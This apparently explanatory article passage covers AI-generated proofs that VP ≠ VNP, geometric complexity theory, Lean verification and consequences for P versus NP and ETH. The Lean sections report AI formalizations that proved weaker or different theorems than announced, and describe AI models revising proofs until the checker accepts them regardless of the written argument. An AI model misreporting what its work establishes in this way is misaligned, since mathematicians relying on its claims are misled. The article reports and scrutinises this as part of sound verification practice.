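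Theorists were also unsure how far this barrier applied to Valiant's conjecture, because Razborov and Rudich had worked with Boolean functions. In 2017 two groups formulated an algebraic version of the barrier, which depends on whether small algebraic circuits can produce polynomials that look random to other small circuits. The evidence that they can is weaker than the evidence for pseudorandom functions.

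Diagonalization has its own barrier, called relativization. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an oracle, or black box, that makes P equal to NP when every computer can consult it, and another that makes them different.

An oracle can separate P from NP by making a string hard to find but easy to check. Suppose it answers "yes" for at most one of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Anyone given that string can check it with one question, but finding it, or establishing that there is none, may take a question for every string. Another kind of oracle makes P and NP equal by solving problems so hard that the ability to check guesses adds no power. A proof of P ≠ NP that worked unchanged with every oracle would also work with this kind, where its conclusion is false. Ordinary diagonalization does work unchanged with every oracle, because it runs the circuits or programs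 on its list without using any details of how they work.

Diagonalization alone therefore can't settle P versus NP, so theorists have looked for arguments to combine with it that fail in the presence of some oracles. Fortnow helped find the best-known one in 1990, when he, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a weak computer can verify the value of a permanent with help from a powerful but untrusted one. Their method replaces yes-or-no formulas with polynomials, a step that can fail when an oracle is present. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved that a stronger barrier, algebrization, prevents this method too from settling P versus NP.

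Aaronson writes that there is "probably also a story to tell" about how the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of relativization, but that he doesn't know how to tell it yet. In the first comment on his post, a reader named Vitor asked whether such a version exists.

The counterpart of an oracle might be an extra operation that computes some fixed, possibly very hard polynomial in one step. If that polynomial were powerful enough, summing over all 0-1 settings of extra variables would add no power, and VP and VNP would be equal for circuits with the extra operation. A proof that ignores the internal structure of circuits would then have to fail. Many algebraic arguments do use that structure. Baur and Strassen's method for computing all partial derivatives, for instance, goes through a circuit one operation at a time, and it fails at an extra operation unless the derivatives of that operation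 are available too. If the new proofs contain a step of this kind, it could be the story that Aaronson is missing.

### Writing a permanent as a determinant

Neither AI proof follows geometric complexity theory (GCT), which has been the best-known program for separating the permanent from the determinant since 2001. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began GCT as a way to attack P versus NP. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic's proof uses "essentially no algebraic geometry", and Aaronson writes that both papers take a more direct approach.

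Geometric complexity theory (GCT) aimed to answer Valiant's original question of how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal a given permanent. The matrix's entries may be constants, variables, or sums of these with constant coefficients. For the 2×2 permanent, changing the sign of one off-diagonal entry is enough, but Jarod Alper, Tristram Bogart and Mauricio Velasco proved that the 3×3 permanent needs a 7×7 matrix.

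Bruno Grenet found a construction of this size in 2011, using the picture of a matrix as a network. For the 3×3 permanent, the network has seven points, one for each set of columns, except that the empty set and the full set share a point. Arrows lead from each set to the sets formed by adding one column to it. An arrow that adds column j as the i-th column has weight aᵢⱼ, the entry in row i and column j. Every point except the shared one also has an arrow to itself with weight 1.

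Any set of closed loops that covers all seven points must consist of a path from the empty set to the full set, which closes because those two sets share a point, and self-arrows at the remaining points. Each path picks a different column for each row, so its weight is one of the six products in the permanent. All six loops have length three, so they count with a plus sign in the determinant. For the n×n permanent, the same method gives a matrix with 2ⁿ − 1 rows, after a change of sign if n is even.

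The known lower bounds were much smaller. In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that the matrix needs at least n²/2 rows by comparing the ranks of the tables of all second derivatives of the determinant and the permanent. Wherever an m×m determinant equals zero, its table has rank at most 2m. The n×n permanent is zero at some matrix where its table has rank n², so 2m must be at least n². This gives the correct answer, 2, for the 2×2 permanent. It gives only 5 for 3×3 and 200 for 20×20, where Grenet's construction uses about a million rows.

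OpenAI improved on this seven weeks before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Fortnow's website has a catalogue of the October manuscripts, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists "A cubic permanent–determinant lower bound". The title indicates that the exponent rose from 2 to 3.

The November proofs give a lower bound that grows faster than any fixed power of n. As Aaronson points out, Anthropic's result implies that the number of rows m must be at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), the same form as the bound for circuits. A circuit can compute an m×m determinant with about m⁴ operations, so m can't be much smaller than the fourth root of the number of operations needed to compute the permanent. Taking the fourth root changes only the constant hidden in the Ω.

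This constant matters for matrices of any practical size. If it is 1 for circuits, it is 1/4 for determinants, and the new bound exceeds n³ only when log₂ n is greater than 1,728, which means n has more than 500 digits. The October bound gives the larger guaranteed minimum for any permanent that one could write down, unless its own constant is extremely small.

GCT's target is also slightly different from VP ≠ VNP. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* notes that the determinant is not known to be complete for VP, so some polynomials with small circuits may need large determinants. The standard conversion turns a polynomial-size circuit into a determinant with up to n^(O(log n)) rows, which is far more than the new lower bound. If someone had proved the same lower bound only for determinants, VP versus VNP would still be open. The AI proofs bound circuit size directly, which also answers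 Valiant's question about determinants.

### How GCT was supposed to work

Mulmuley and Sohoni wanted to use the symmetries of the two polynomials. Multiplying a matrix on the left by A and on the right by B leaves its determinant unchanged if the determinants of A and B multiply to 1. The permanent has far fewer symmetries. Reordering the rows or columns, or scaling them by factors that multiply to 1, leaves it unchanged, but adding one row to another usually changes it. Each polynomial's symmetries determine it up to a constant factor. A random polynomial has almost no symmetries, so theorists hoped that an argument based on symmetry would avoid the natural proofs barrier.

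The program compares sets of polynomials called orbit closures. The orbit closure of a polynomial contains every polynomial that can be obtained from it, or approximated, by linear changes of variables. For example, the orbit closure of x³ + y³ contains x²y, which linear changes of variables can approximate but not produce exactly. Border circuits use the same kind of approximation.

If the determinant of an m×m matrix could express the permanent, the permanent's orbit closure would lie inside the determinant's. (To give both polynomials the same degree, one first multiplies the permanent by a power of an extra variable.) Representation theory, which studies symmetries using matrices, breaks the functions on each orbit closure into standard building blocks. If the permanent's closure lies inside the determinant's, no block can occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant. A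 block that does occur more often for the permanent is called an obstruction, and finding one would prove that the permanent needs a matrix with more than m rows.

Obstructions proved very hard to find. The simplest kind would be a block that occurs for the permanent but never for the determinant. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova showed that such obstructions can't prove a superpolynomial lower bound. That left the harder task of comparing how many times a block occurs for each polynomial.

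Research close to GCT was still producing results when the AI proofs came out. *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026), a paper from the same month, shows that the determinant's orbit closure has a finite quotient, while the permanent's has an infinite one. A quotient is formed by treating certain elements as equal. The paper also gives explicit polynomials that a restricted kind of algebraic computation can approximate but not compute exactly.

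AI had also contributed to the mathematics around GCT. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists work on two old conjectures under the heading "Representation Theory (GCT-adjacent)". Saxl's conjecture concerns whether the square of a single building block of the symmetric group's representations can contain every building block. Foulkes' conjecture compares how often blocks occur in two related constructions, the kind of comparison GCT needs.

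Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that he "could not say" what the new proof means for the future of GCT. The program has lost its most famous intermediate goal. OpenAI's bound also covers border circuits, so it settles the version of the determinant question that GCT works with, which allows approximations. But the gap between the new lower bounds and the known methods for computing the permanent is enormous, and Mulmuley and Sohoni's larger aim, P versus NP, is still open. GCT could contribute to either problem, though there is now a rival method that has already produced a superpolynomial bound.

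### Explanations and rewrites

The explanations theorists published in the first days do not describe the proofs in detail. Fortnow and Aaronson write a few sentences about the method, and Gil's three-minute explainer covers only the meaning of the theorem.

A month earlier, Fortnow had described what he wants from an explanation, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a tool for proving lower bounds on shallow Boolean circuits. When he began to present the steps, his advisor Michael Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which Fortnow didn't have. He really understood the lemma only years later, after he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

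He told the story in response to complaints about how badly OpenAI had written its October papers. He thought early versions of human proofs were often no clearer. He found that Claude wrote up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, and he noted that readers who get stuck can now ask an AI for help. He hoped that humans, with or without AI, would produce simpler and possibly stronger versions of the important results.

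Other theorists were already rewriting AI proofs in this way. Aaronson mentions a preprint that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs. It gives a method for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the input and without random choices. The problem had been open for decades. The three credit OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model with the main ideas, and say they verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

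## Whether a computer-checked proof is enough

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the Lean code is almost certainly true. But someone still has to confirm that this statement means VP ≠ VNP, and the written paper may contain errors that the Lean code does not. Theorists had been arguing about these two separate problems since October, when OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once.

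### What Lean checks

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a few basic axioms. As Anthropic explains in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, but Lean needs every one.

Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). Clemens Lautemann gave a short proof that the polynomial hierarchy contains every problem a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error. One step requires nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. For k = 2, this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. People ignore such short inputs in a proof on paper, but a Lean proof has to handle them separately.

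A harder part is proving that a computer can combine some strings and run a fast program on the results in polynomial time, a claim so obvious that Fortnow left it out of his own write-up. Proving this in Lean means working through the operations of a formal model of a computer, which he calls "very complicated". Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of the kind of result he was discussing, and he suggested that readers might ignore what he had written. VP ≠ VNP avoids this difficulty anyway, because its definitions require polynomials and a count of operations but no model of a computer.

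Lean code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven short files that all compile. One proves that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Two of the six misleading files rely on an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, which shows up in a list of the axioms used. Another bypasses the kernel, and running the kernel again catches it. The remaining three use misleading definitions. They pass every automated test, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem. For example, if someone defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself but forgets to exclude 1, the proof that 1 is prime is valid.

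The kernel may have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false theorem through. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each.

### Which definitions a reader would have to inspect

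Readers don't need to go through all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's code to know what it proves. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, any remaining mistake has to be in the final statement or the definitions it uses. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already defines fields and polynomials, so the definitions of circuits, VP and VNP need the most attention. A mistake in any of these could change the theorem.

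| Definition | What it must allow or require | Effect of a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Any intermediate result can be reused | Without reuse, the theorem would cover only formulas, which may need to be far larger than circuits |
| Constants | Circuits can use every number in the field, including negative ones | With only nonnegative real constants, the lower bound would be one that Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 |
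| VNP | The degree has the same kind of limit as in VP | Without the limit, the theorem would be trivial |
| Field | The field is arbitrary | A proof for the rational numbers alone would not support the title of Anthropic's paper |

The missing degree limit would be the easiest error to overlook. If the definition of VNP omitted this limit, VNP would contain x^(2ⁿ), whose degree is too high for VP, and the two classes would differ for a reason unrelated to the permanent. A few lines of Lean could prove that they differ, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

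Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson reports a slip of this kind in either company's code. Two companies also formalized the same conjecture, which is some reassurance because both would have had to get the definitions wrong. The reassurance would be stronger if people had written one of the versions, since two AI models may well make similar mistakes.

### Who had checked the two proofs

Anthropic stated in its repository at release that no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Naru News reported on 25 November that this was still true. According to the publishers, Lean had verified every step, but only AI had examined whether the Lean statement expresses Valiant's conjecture. 新智元 also pointed out that Lean can't detect a missing assumption or an altered definition, so people would have to check for these themselves.

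Such an inspection can begin quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, the day it was announced (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He compiled all 175,187 modules and confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran the kernel again on every module and gave the whole proof to two independently written checkers, both of which accepted it. One took less than 28 minutes.

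Sutherland also used a tool that compares the theorems in the code with a separately published statement of what the proof is supposed to establish. This leaves much less human work, because a mathematician only has to read the statement and its definitions. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the checkers, not Claude, produced the verdicts.

Neither VP ≠ VNP proof seems to have had a comparable public audit by early December. Computing time can hardly be the reason. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives the Riemann proof's length as 17.4 million lines, more than 200 times that of Anthropic's code for VP ≠ VNP.

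### The dispute over AI formalizations

In his first post on the theorem, Aaronson writes that the Lean certificates establish correctness "considerably *beyond* what we'd normally demand" of a journal paper. A day later, he adds that he now presumes any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic to be correct unless he hears otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean.

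He is right about the individual steps. Referees rarely check every line of a long paper, while the kernel checks every step of a formal proof. But a referee reads the theorem in ordinary mathematical language and would probably notice if it were the wrong theorem. Journal review therefore normally provides the one check still missing for VP ≠ VNP.

That check matters because several of OpenAI's earlier formalizations did not match its claims. According to Novaknown, about 38 of the 290 Lean files that came with the October papers, or 13%, did not state their paper's theorem. In a more prominent case, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean code for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proves a weaker theorem than the company had announced. Anthropic disclosed in its paper on the same result that AI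 models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI compared it with the printed version.

If the Lean statement is wrong or weaker than the announced theorem, the theorem may still be true, but the part Lean did not cover rests on the written argument, as it would in an ordinary paper. Written arguments can be wrong, as when OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October papers because of a sign error. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. But three is a small share of 722, which gives Aaronson's presumption some support even for papers without Lean.

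Gasarch had identified the same risk in October. He wrote on Computational Complexity that the danger was coding a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies something other than what people intended. He did not consider bugs in Lean to be the issue. He thought Lean had a good track record but was now in "uncharted territory". He expected humans to read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write better versions, and he ended each prediction with "This will take time." His concern applies directly to VP ≠ VNP, though a specialist could settle it by reading the definitions.

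Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen warn in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that a correct Lean proof can accompany an incorrect argument in ordinary language. In one of their examples, they asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which would make p(0) equal to −1 when it is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check did not show that the original argument was correct.

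They found similar discrepancies in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The written proof bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean code also has a different formula and a different argument for a bound involving the fluid's pressure. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to look for mistranslations, it spent about three minutes on each discrepancy, so AI can help with the comparison too.

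Their explanation is that an AI model which has to produce a valid Lean proof will keep revising until the kernel accepts one. The result doesn't have to follow the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model needs a different one to produce a valid proof. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, predicting whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. But this theorem is about a method that must work for every possible text, and a reader can still compare one 70-page paper with its Lean code.

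Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the theorem. They write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they don't say whether OpenAI's written proof is right. They ask that written AI proofs go through the same review as any others.

This is compatible with Aaronson's position, though his tone suggests otherwise. He attacks people who seize on "a minor discrepancy between the Lean and informal proofs", or on unused Lean code, to deny that AI is solving these problems. In the post on VP ≠ VNP, he predicted that "boatloads of morons" would do so and added that he would be happy to hear from experts about any real technical issue. A discrepancy in an intermediate estimate doesn't affect the theorem if the Lean proof is complete without that estimate. His dismissal would be unfair to someone who had found a wrong definition in the final statement, but he doesn't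 describe that kind of objection.

The Navier–Stokes critique came out in October, before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, so it can't be about them. If the VP ≠ VNP papers had the same problem, VP and VNP would still be different, but a lemma in one of the papers might be false. OpenAI's bound for border circuits is more at risk, because the company's Lean code doesn't cover it and it depends on the written proof. Gasarch's post also refers readers to Peter Woit, a well-known critic of string theory whom he calls a "Lean-skeptic". Woit's criticism also came more than a month before the November proofs.

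### Correct proofs that nobody understands yet

In Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (March 2026), Fortnow says that a proof settles whether a statement is true and also gives an understanding of why. No certificate can provide that understanding. Aaronson also separates correctness from understanding, and he is confident that the AI proofs are correct but thinks it might take years to understand them.

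OpenAI's October proof of the unique games conjecture had a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had worked for many years toward a proof of the conjecture herself. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published in *The Mathocalypse* the messages she sent while reading the paper.

She complained that the paper used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule this out, and that many citations were irrelevant or confusing. To find out what one central component did, she needed to know how well it accepts correct solutions and how reliably it rejects bad ones. The paper stated neither in one place, so she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced them together from passages throughout the text. The proof also relied on a strange new error-correcting code,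 and she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. But she thought there was a lot to learn from this proof.

Gasarch agreed that most, perhaps all, of the October papers were hard to read even for experts. Fortnow had asked Claude for a better version of the unique games proof and gotten one, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

Fortnow was less troubled, because human proofs can be just as hard to follow. He admits on the blog Computational Complexity that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a landmark result on checking proofs by reading only a few of their bits, even though he had heard the authors lecture on it. In such cases he trusts the authors and hopes that other people have read the paper. Irit Dinur later found a much more accessible proof. Fortnow recalls Noam Nisan's remark that a badly written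 proof can lead to better understanding because readers have to work out the details themselves, but he doesn't think this excuses bad writing.

The comparison with the PCP theorem is limited because its authors understood their proof and could answer questions about it, while an AI proof may have no human who understands it when it comes out. Lean lets readers believe the theorem without trusting the authors, but it doesn't give them anyone to ask about the proof. Readers can question an AI model instead, as Moshkovitz did.

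The VP ≠ VNP papers seem to have caused less trouble. Fortnow published an outline of Anthropic's argument within 21 hours of its release, and neither he nor Aaronson complains about the writing in his post on the theorem. Anthropic's researchers had helped with the presentation, which may have made a difference. Still, outlining two cases takes much less understanding than explaining why the method succeeds where others failed.

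A Lean certificate changes how a theorist can read such a paper. Fortnow normally assumes a new proof is wrong until it convinces him. With VP ≠ VNP, a reader who has checked that the formal statement is correct no longer needs to wonder whether the theorem is true, and can concentrate on how the proof works. But anyone who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere should check that the Lean code proves the same lemma, or read the written proof as skeptically as usual.

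## What the result implies for P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog that it doesn't even imply the most similar statement about ordinary circuits. It is still weak evidence, and Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP by one percentage point.

### The Boolean counterpart of Valiant's conjecture

Fortnow matches VNP with #P, the class of counting problems, and VP with the class of functions that have small, shallow Boolean circuits, although the names suggest NP and P. #P is the natural counterpart of VNP because a polynomial in VNP is a sum over all ways of setting some variables to 0 or 1. The Boolean circuits apply AND, OR and NOT to 0s and 1s, and they must have polynomial size and depth O((log n)²), meaning at most a constant times (log n)². As in VP, each input length can have a different circuit, and no single program has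 to produce them all.

Each operation in these circuits combines at most two values, and the depth is the running time of a computer that can perform any number of such operations at once. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. Adding them one after another gives depth 1,023, but adding them in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, gives depth 10.

Fortnow includes a limit on depth because every circuit in VP has a shallow equivalent. In 1983, Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff showed how to rebuild any such circuit with depth O((log n)²) while keeping its size polynomial. Their method depends on VP's limit on degree. It breaks a polynomial of degree d into pieces of about half the degree, then breaks up those pieces, so about log₂ d rounds are enough. Adding the pieces in each round takes depth of order log n. Nobody knows how to do the same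 for every Boolean circuit of polynomial size, and most theorists doubt it is possible.

The Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP is that some #P functions have no Boolean circuits of polynomial size and depth O((log n)²). Fortnow notes that this is weaker than the statement that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits. A circuit that counts solutions also shows whether any exist, so small, shallow circuits for counting would give small circuits for all of NP.

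The reverse need not hold, because counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is easy. A computer can quickly decide whether every worker can have a different job they are qualified for, but nobody knows a fast way to count the possible assignments. The number of assignments is the permanent of a 0-1 matrix. Fortnow would still consider a proof of the Boolean analogue a major separation of complexity classes.

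### Why the theorem does not carry over

Deriving the Boolean analogue from VP ≠ VNP would require turning any small, shallow Boolean circuit for counting into a small algebraic circuit for the permanent. Nobody knows how to do this, and Boolean circuits can do some things that algebraic circuits can't. For example, a Boolean circuit can test whether a number is zero by checking that all its bits are 0. No algebraic circuit over the rational numbers can output 1 for zero and 0 for every other number, because it computes a polynomial, and a polynomial in one variable with infinitely many roots is 0 everywhere.

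Fortnow also contrasts the difficulty of testing Boolean and algebraic circuits. Deciding whether any input makes a Boolean circuit output 1 is NP-complete, even for circuits with only two layers, one of ANDs and one of ORs. The corresponding question for an algebraic circuit in VP is whether its polynomial is nonzero. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, this can be tested quickly by evaluating the polynomial at random inputs.

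For example, the circuit x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND x₁₀ outputs 1 for only one of its 1,024 possible inputs, so testing a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of showing that such an input exists. The corresponding polynomial, x₁x₂…x₁₀, has degree 10. If each variable is a random whole number from 0 to 999, the lemma limits the chance of getting zero to 10/1,000, or 1%. The exact chance is 0.996%, since the product is zero only when at least one variable is zero. The chance that three independent trials all give zero is less than one in a million.

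The input that satisfies this circuit is easy to see, but a complicated two-layer circuit may also have only one satisfying input, with no obvious way to find it. With 100 variables, a random guess would find that input about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But the random test for polynomials stays reliable at degree 100 if the values come from a larger range.

Translating the Boolean problem into a polynomial doesn't help. If AND becomes multiplication and NOT x becomes 1 − x, the circuit x AND NOT x becomes x(1 − x). No input satisfies the circuit, but the polynomial is nonzero, since it equals −2 at x = 2. The random test uses values other than 0 and 1, and the Boolean circuit isn't defined for those values.

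This contrast concerns how easy a circuit is to analyze rather than what it can compute. It makes it plausible that lower bounds are easier to prove for algebraic circuits, but it doesn't show that Boolean circuits are better at computing permanents, so Fortnow writes only that algebraic circuits "could be much weaker".

He concludes that the proof provides no technique for handling the full power of computation, which would be needed to separate P from NP. Varun Kanade similarly said, according to 张, that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, though the same article suggests that the AI proofs may offer new ideas for attacking it. Fortnow had already called for new techniques on 4 November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), so the VP ≠ VNP proofs did not supply the techniques he thought were missing.

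Neither man has shown that the new method can't be adapted. But adapting it to Boolean circuits would at first prove only the Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP, which is a statement about counting with shallow circuits. Proving P ≠ NP would also require extending the method to circuits of any polynomial depth and from counting to deciding, and overcoming the barriers to Boolean lower bounds.

### The implication in the other direction

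According to Naru News, P ≠ NP in its circuit form is known to imply VP ≠ VNP, though for some kinds of numbers this requires another conjecture. The circuit form is the statement that some NP problem has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. It is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because every problem in P has such circuits.

Peter Bürgisser proved the implication in 2000 by assuming that VP equals VNP. The permanent would then have small algebraic circuits. A Boolean circuit could do the same additions and multiplications in binary, which would let it count the solutions of NP problems and so decide whether any exist.

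The difficulty is that an algebraic circuit may use any number in its field as a constant, including √2, which has infinitely many binary digits. Bürgisser solves this by calculating modulo a prime, keeping only remainders. Modulo 7, the number 3 can replace √2, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. No number can replace √2 modulo 5, because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1 and 4. If a circuit also uses the cube root of 2, the prime must work for both constants. Modulo 31, for example, 8 can replace √2 and 4 can replace the cube root, because 8² and 4³ are both 64, which leaves remainder 2.

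The prime must also be large enough to recover the number of solutions and short enough for a small circuit to handle. Bürgisser assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis to guarantee that such a prime exists for fields that contain the rational numbers. The proof for finite fields doesn't need this assumption, because a Boolean circuit can represent their constants directly.

Three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs came out, Alpöge and Claude proved a generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians use this name for several statements. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* uses it for the statement about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function used to study how primes are distributed among the possible remainders after division by a fixed number. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists this version among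 the results proved.

It is enough for √2, which has a counterpart modulo an odd prime exactly when the prime leaves remainder 1 or 7 when divided by 8. No rule based on remainders covers the cube root of 2. For arbitrary constants, Bürgisser's argument uses the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. There is one such function for each number system formed by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers.

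On 29 November, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the proof to two large groups of these systems. They are the totally real fields, whose defining equations have only real solutions, and the CM fields, whose defining equations have no real solutions. Adding the cube root of 2 to the rational numbers gives a field in neither group, because x³ = 2 has one real solution and two complex ones. The two proofs therefore don't provide everything Bürgisser assumed.

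But the implication "if NP has no small circuits, then VP ≠ VNP" now holds without his assumption, because its conclusion has been proved over every field. Before November, the implication also meant that finding small algebraic circuits for the permanent would show that NP has small circuits. The proofs rule out this way of showing it, which is a modest reason to be more confident that P ≠ NP.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

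A month earlier, AI had given theorists a reason to be less confident. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has three variables, any of which may be negated, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the best methods before October took about 1.3ⁿ.

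P ≠ NP means only that no algorithm for 3-SAT runs in polynomial time. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the stronger claim that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers might reduce the 1.3 above to 1.2 or 1.1, but they could not get arbitrarily close to 1.

Theorists used ETH to estimate the difficulty of many other problems. For example, ETH implied that the running time for finding k users who are all friends with each other, among n users, must have an exponent of n that grows in proportion to k. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that such consequences may still be true even though ETH is false.

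OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October. Its algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, not only three, and also counts the solutions. For n variables and m conditions, Fortnow gives its running time as

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day. The o(n) in its title is an exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n, which the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) ruled out. Anthropic's algorithm also counts solutions, which doesn't conflict with VP ≠ VNP because the lower bound for the permanent is far smaller than the time these algorithms take.

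Human theorists soon simplified the argument. Fortnow recommends an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass used OpenAI's Astra model extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

The saving is tiny for any realistic input. With the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is still n at 65,536 variables. It falls to three quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ variables and half of n at 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. The algorithm itself saves work only on even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every setting if the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts on the Computational Complexity blog that no version will ever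 beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method practical solvers use, which derives a new condition from each dead end.

The refutation also leaves many NP problems as hard as before. The best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables to improve on this. The simplest translation uses at least one variable for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, so 20 cities require at least 400 variables. To match the existing 2²⁰ steps, a 3-SAT algorithm would need an exponent of one twentieth the number of variables. For n cities, the exponent would have to be 1/n times the number of variables, and the factor log log n / √log n shrinks far more slowly than 1/n.

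Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that every NP problem would have a subexponential algorithm only if the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT grew more slowly than every fixed power of n, such as n^0.1. The new algorithms are far from achieving this. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time O(2^(n^c)). This sets nearly the same threshold. Under this weaker hypothesis, 3-SAT would still be very hard, and nothing the AI models have found contradicts it.

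### Why Aaronson's confidence moved so little

The physicist Daniel Harlow asked Aaronson whether the proof of VP ≠ VNP had made him more confident that P ≠ NP. Aaronson said it had, and gave his confidence at three points. Converting these figures to odds makes the changes clearer.

| When | Confidence that P ≠ NP | Odds in favor | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refutation of ETH | 97% | about 32 to 1 | |
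| After the refutation | 95% | 19 to 1 | divided by 1.7 |
| After VP ≠ VNP | 96% | 24 to 1 | multiplied by 1.26 |

The last change is small because people who believed P ≠ NP already expected VP ≠ VNP. By Bürgisser's theorem, leaving aside its conditions, VP ≠ VNP must be true if NP has no small circuits. If NP does have small circuits, VP ≠ VNP could be true or false. The proof therefore supports P ≠ NP only to the extent that VP ≠ VNP might have been false if NP had small circuits.

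If Aaronson is about equally confident in P ≠ NP and its circuit form, the increase in his odds from 19 to 24 implies that he gave VP ≠ VNP a 19/24 chance, or about 79%, of being true even if NP has small circuits. His overall confidence in VP ≠ VNP would then have been 95% plus 79% of the remaining 5%, or about 99%. Aaronson published no such figure, but it is plausible for a conjecture that specialists widely believed. A proof of something he was already 99% sure of could not have raised his confidence in P ≠ NP much. Theorists were surprised that anyone could prove VP ≠ VNP, which has more to do with how soon a proof of P ≠ NP might come than with whether P ≠ NP is true.

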